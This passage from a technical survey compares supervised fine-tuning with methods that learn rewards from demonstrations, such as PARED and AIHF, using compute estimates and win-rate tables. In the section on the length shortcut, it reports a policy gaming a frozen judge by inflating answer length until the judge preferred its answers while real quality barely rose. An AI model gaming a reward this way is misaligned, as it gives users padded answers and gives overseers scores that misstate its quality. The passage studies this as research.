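SFT needs one model and a fixed set of answers. Learning a reward from the same answers usually also requires generating text, and sometimes training a second network. Li and colleagues estimate the time and memory their two algorithms need, assuming that the reward model and the policy are the same size. RFT, which has a separate reward model, takes as long as two SFT runs plus the time to generate an answer to every training prompt. It also has to hold one model in memory while it trains the other. IRFT, which uses the policy's implicit reward, takes as long as one SFT run plus the same generation time, and needs no more memory than SFT. The IRFT estimate looks optimistic, because each step trains on two answers where SFT trains on one, and the loss also needs the reference model's probabilities for both.

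Generation is slow because a model writes one token at a time, whereas it can train on all the tokens of an existing answer at once. Wulfmeier and colleagues timed generation and training on their T5 models. On T5-base, the smallest, a likelihood update took 189 milliseconds, an update of offline inverse soft-Q-learning (likelihood with a penalty on values) took 196, and a GAIL update took 451. Unlike the offline method, GAIL also requires the model to generate a batch of answers, which took another 443 milliseconds.

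The table shows each time as a multiple of the time an SFT update takes on the same model. The RFT and IRFT rows are only rough estimates because they combine Li and colleagues' formulas with the T5 sampling times.

| Method | T5-base | T5-large | T5-XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Offline inverse soft-Q-learning | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| IRFT (estimate) | 3.3 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| RFT (estimate) | 4.3 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
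| GAIL, including sampling | 4.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 |

Timings like these depend on hardware and code, and the smaller batches used for SFT exaggerate the differences. The IRFT experiments also saved time by training the model on each of its answers twice, which would lower the estimate to between 1.9 and 2.6 times the computing time of SFT. Even so, Li and colleagues compared IRFT with SFT after equal numbers of passes over the data, so IRFT had more computing time.

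A judge takes far more computation when it is larger than the policy. In RAL, the best judge for Countdown-Code was about 19 times the size of the policy. Training on a text takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it, so scoring an answer with that judge takes about as much computation as six SFT updates of the policy on text of the same length, and training the judge on the answer takes about as much as 19 updates. RAL limits this computation by showing the judge only the final answer, which is often much shorter than the reasoning before it.

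### A judge with eight features

Wiliński and colleagues go to the other extreme with Projected Alignment Reward Estimated from Demonstrations (PARED), whose judge is a logistic regression on eight features of an answer. Two are scores for helpfulness and harmlessness, five describe the mix of topics, and the last is length. With φ for the features, the judge and the reward are

$$D(x,y)=\sigma\Big(b+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i+\sum_{i\le j}w_{ij}\,\phi_i\phi_j\Big),\qquad r(x,y)=\log D(x,y)$$

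The judge has 44 weights and a constant, which take almost no time to fit. It can detect only differences in the averages of the features, their squares and their products.

The judge itself takes little compute, but scoring helpfulness and harmlessness takes much more, because a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model has to process every answer that the 3-billion-parameter policy writes. PARED therefore relies on another model's quality scores as well as on demonstrations, which it uses to set how much those scores count.

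For the main experiment, GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 demonstrations for Anthropic-HH prompts, half for adults and half for children. Each audience has its own judge, but a single policy, trained with GRPO and a KL penalty, serves both. After a short warm-up, PARED refits the judges for every new batch of answers. Recent answers and their matching demonstrations get half the weight, and the initial data gets the other half.

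### Replacing SFT or following it

Wiliński and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to compare each trained model's answers with those of the starting model on 400 new prompts per audience. Gemini judged every pair in both orders, and they dropped the pairs on which its two verdicts differed. They repeated the experiment with 500 demonstrations, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma policy, and with UltraFeedback prompts answered by DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives win rates in per cent, with margins of error of about three to five points.

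| Training | Qwen, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen, 500 demonstrations | Gemma, 4,000 demonstrations | Qwen on UltraFeedback, 4,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 79.0 | 57.9 | 50.1 | 56.1 |
| PARED | 72.1 | 64.6 | 51.7 | 71.7 |
| SFT, then PARED | 85.8 | 65.5 | 61.8 | 66.6 |
| SFT, then DPO | 82.0 | – | 54.2 | – |
| RL on the two quality scores | 72.4 | – | 68.4 | – |
| SFT, then RL on the two quality scores | 73.8 | – | 75.9 | – |

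In the main experiment, PARED worked better after SFT than in place of it. DPO, with the demonstrations as preferred answers and the model's own answers as rejected ones, came close enough that the margins of error overlapped. In the other three settings, SFT achieved little, and PARED alone did about as well or better. But with 500 demonstrations, SFT made only one pass over the data while PARED trained for the full 1,250 steps, so SFT may have stopped too early.

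Running SFT before PARED never clearly hurt results. On UltraFeedback, PARED alone scored five points higher than the combination, but the difference is within the margins of error. Win rates against a shared opponent are also an imprecise way to rank methods. When Gemini judged the Gemma models directly against each other, SFT followed by PARED beat SFT alone 65.9% of the time, a larger gap than you would expect from the table.

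None of these runs shows that a reward can replace SFT altogether, because both policies were "instruct" models, which their developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. "PARED alone" therefore means skipping only the SFT on the new demonstrations.

In the last two rows of the table, RL maximises the average of the two quality scores without using a judge or the demonstrated answers. Without SFT, Qwen did as well this way as with PARED, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable. After SFT, PARED was 12 points ahead. Wiliński and colleagues take this as support for learning how the features characterise demonstrations instead of maximising the scores. But on Gemma, maximising the scores beat PARED by 14 points after SFT and 17 without it.

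PARED's gain after SFT also didn't come from a closer match to the demonstrations. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the feature distributions of the policy and the demonstrations, where zero means they are identical. Without SFT, PARED reduced Qwen's distance from 0.065 to 0.020. SFT alone reduced it to 0.0075, and PARED then raised it to 0.024, even though Gemini preferred the resulting answers. The gain may therefore come more from the quality scores than from imitation.

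A reranking test suggests the same conclusion. A judge fitted to answers from another model, GPT-OSS-20B, ranked a random demonstration above a random model answer 83% of the time for adults and 91% for children. But when it picked the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers, its choice beat a random one only 54% of the time for adults, which is consistent with chance, and 63% for children. Telling demonstrations from model answers therefore seems easier than picking the best of one model's answers, although the 16 candidates were often similar, so there may have been little to gain from choosing among them.

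### The length shortcut

Because the reward uses a small set of features, we can see how a policy exploits it. In the judges fitted before training, the weights on length and squared length were positive for both audiences, so longer answers tended to score higher. Wiliński and colleagues then trained the SFT model with these judges frozen. Average answer length rose from 574 tokens to 1,480, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the judges almost always ranked the policy's answers above the demonstrations, but the policy's win rate against the starting model was only 58.1%.

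With refitting, answers grew to only 648 tokens and the win rate reached 85.8%. This agrees with the GAD experiments on frozen judges. When the starting model hadn't been through SFT, freezing the judge lowered the win rate less, from 72.1% to 67.0%.

Removing length from the features made refitting almost unnecessary. The table gives the win rates for Qwen with 4,000 demonstrations.

| Starting point | With length, frozen | With length, refitted | Without length, frozen | Without length, refitted |
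|---|---|---|---|---|
| No SFT | 67.0 | 72.1 | 83.2 | 84.6 |
| After SFT | 58.1 | 85.8 | 83.7 | 84.6 |

These figures complicate the conclusion that PARED works best after SFT. Without the length feature, PARED alone scored 84.6%, the same as SFT followed by PARED and above the 79.0% for SFT alone. Wiliński and colleagues caution that Gemini judged the runs with and without length in separate batches. This probably had little effect, since the win rate for SFT on 500 demonstrations was 57.9% in one batch and 58.0% in another. The choice of features therefore seems to matter more than the order of the stages, and a developer has to make that choice before training.

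### Fitting one reward to both kinds of data

Another option is to merge the stages. Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, propose Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), which fits a single reward to demonstrations and preference pairs together:

$$\max_\theta\; w\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

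Here π_θ is the best policy for the reward r_θ under a KL penalty, and *w* is the weight on the demonstrations. With *w* = 0, the method reduces to ordinary reward modelling followed by RL. Training alternates between improving the policy on the current reward and updating the reward. Each reward update combines RFT's step on demonstrations with the usual step on preference pairs.

The argument against separate stages is that they can give too much weight to a small number of comparisons. SFT gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the demonstrations. RL with β = 1 then multiplies the odds between answers by the odds learned from the preference pairs, however few pairs there are. Suppose two answers are equally good, 100 demonstrations split 50–50, and ten comparisons happen to split 6–4. The two-stage policy gives the first answer 60%. AIHF pools the demonstrations and comparisons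 and gives it 56/110, or about 51%.

A developer could fix this case by raising β. At β = 10, the two-stage policy also gives the first answer a probability of 51%. But changing β doesn't help when the demonstrations are the noisy data. If ten demonstrations split 6–4 and 100 comparisons split 50–50, the learned rewards are equal, so RL leaves the first answer at the SFT policy's 60% for any β. AIHF again gives it 51%.

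Pooling assumes that demonstrators and annotators express the same preferences equally well. Suppose demonstrators write the better of two answers 60% of the time and annotators choose it 90% of the time. A policy trained on equal amounts of pooled data then gives the better answer 75% of the time, while the two-stage policy gives it 93% of the time. Where judging is easier than writing, a developer would probably want the higher rate.

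In the smaller language experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model learned from 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preference pairs from Anthropic-HH. A public reward model gave AIHF's answers an average score of 1.17, compared with 0.71 for RLHF and 0.63 for SPIN. With 10,000 pairs, RLHF's score rose to 0.90, while AIHF's barely changed, at 1.19. This fits the claim that demonstrations matter most when preference data are scarce.

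The larger experiment started from a Mistral-7B model that had already been through SFT and used 208,000 UltraChat demonstrations and 61,000 UltraFeedback pairs. PPO needed more memory than was available, so AIHF trained its policy with online DPO. The table gives averages on the older Open LLM Leaderboard.

| Method | Data | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 59.46 |
| SPIN | Demonstrations | 60.35 |
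| DPO | Preference pairs | 63.19 |
| DPO loss plus SFT loss | Both | 64.29 |
| DPO loss plus SPIN loss | Both | 64.50 |
| AIHF | Both | 64.75 |

Adding the ordinary SFT loss to DPO raised the average score by 1.10 points, without a separate reward model or new samples. AIHF scored 1.56 points above DPO, so its separate reward model and new answers together added about half a point. The results therefore support training on demonstrations and preferences together more than they support learning an explicit reward from demonstrations. All of the gain from the SFT loss came from TruthfulQA, and it depended on giving demonstrations a very small weight. The average was about 64.3 at *w* = 0.0001, but only 63.46 at *w* = 0.01, barely above DPO.

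Li, Zeng and colleagues also tested the learned reward on RewardBench. Training on both kinds of data raised accuracy from 71.2% to 72.6%. Accuracy on reasoning rose by 7.5 points, while accuracy in the other categories changed little or fell slightly.

The clearest test of whether AIHF could replace SFT was on simulated robots. AIHF started from a random policy, while RLHF started from one trained by behaviour cloning on the same high-quality demonstrations. AIHF still ended well ahead, and RL barely improved the cloned policy. But the preference pairs compared only poor and mediocre behaviour, so a reward learned from them alone gave little guidance on how to improve a policy that was already good. Developers of language models usually try to include strong answers in their pairs.

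### Whether gains at the SFT stage last

A method that improves the SFT model may not improve the finished one, because later training changes the model again. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters with SFT and then GRPO on mathematics problems with verifiable rewards. The project used more than a million GPU hours. They varied the amount of SFT data, the number of passes over it and the choice of examples, then measured average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks.

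Better SFT scores often didn't lead to better final models. Mistral-NeMo-12B kept improving during SFT for up to four passes over the same data, but its accuracy after RL stopped improving beyond two passes. Training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones but led to worse results after RL. With Qwen3-4B, repeated passes raised the SFT score well above the base model's but lowered the final score after RL. SFT followed by RL sometimes did worse than RL alone. For Llama-3-8B, SFT scores explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy.

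Two other measurements were better predictors of accuracy after RL. One was the loss on held-out demonstrations, which rises when a model starts to memorise its training data. The other was Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct. The table shows how well each measurement ranked the SFT models by their accuracy after RL, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

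| Measured after SFT | Llama, varying data size and passes | Mistral, varying data size and passes | Llama, varying choice of examples | Mistral, varying choice of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one attempt | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Pass@64 probably works because it measures how many problems GRPO can learn from. Suppose one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 40% of the time. The first model has higher accuracy, 50% against 40%, but its Pass@64 is also 50%, and RL has no correct answers to reinforce on the other half. The second model has a Pass@64 of almost 100%, so RL could in principle raise its accuracy far above 50%.

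The usual comparisons between reward learning and SFT may measure the wrong thing. Dynamic Fine-Tuning concentrates probability on likely tokens, which could leave RL with fewer different solutions to explore. Inverse soft-Q-learning produces more varied answers, so it may do better after RL than its modest accuracy gains suggest. Wulfmeier and colleagues leave open whether the extra variety helps later training. They measured variety by overlap in wording, so 64 answers could count as varied even if they all used the same wrong method.

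Held-out loss may be a less reliable guide for models trained on a reward. In the EBFT experiments, RL with verifiable rewards raised both this loss and accuracy, so a high loss doesn't necessarily mean that such a model has memorised anything. Pass@64 avoids this problem, but it needs answers that a program can check. Kang and colleagues tested only mathematics and GRPO, and their predictors may not work for writing or for RL with a learned reward.

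The experiments with RFT, IRFT, RARO, RAL and PARED stopped after training on a reward derived from demonstrations. None continued through preference learning and RL with verifiable rewards and then compared the final model with one that started from ordinary SFT. The nearest evidence comes from Wang, Cheng and colleagues, whose alternative SFT losses improved results only after DPO, but those losses don't train a separate reward.

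A gain from reward learning could also disappear after RL. When Kang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B more SFT examples, its score after SFT rose substantially, but its score after RL stayed the same. Mistral, trained the same way, kept its improvement after RL. A lead of one or two points over SFT, typical of the IRFT and SPIN results on newer checkpoints, could easily disappear on a model that behaves like Qwen3.
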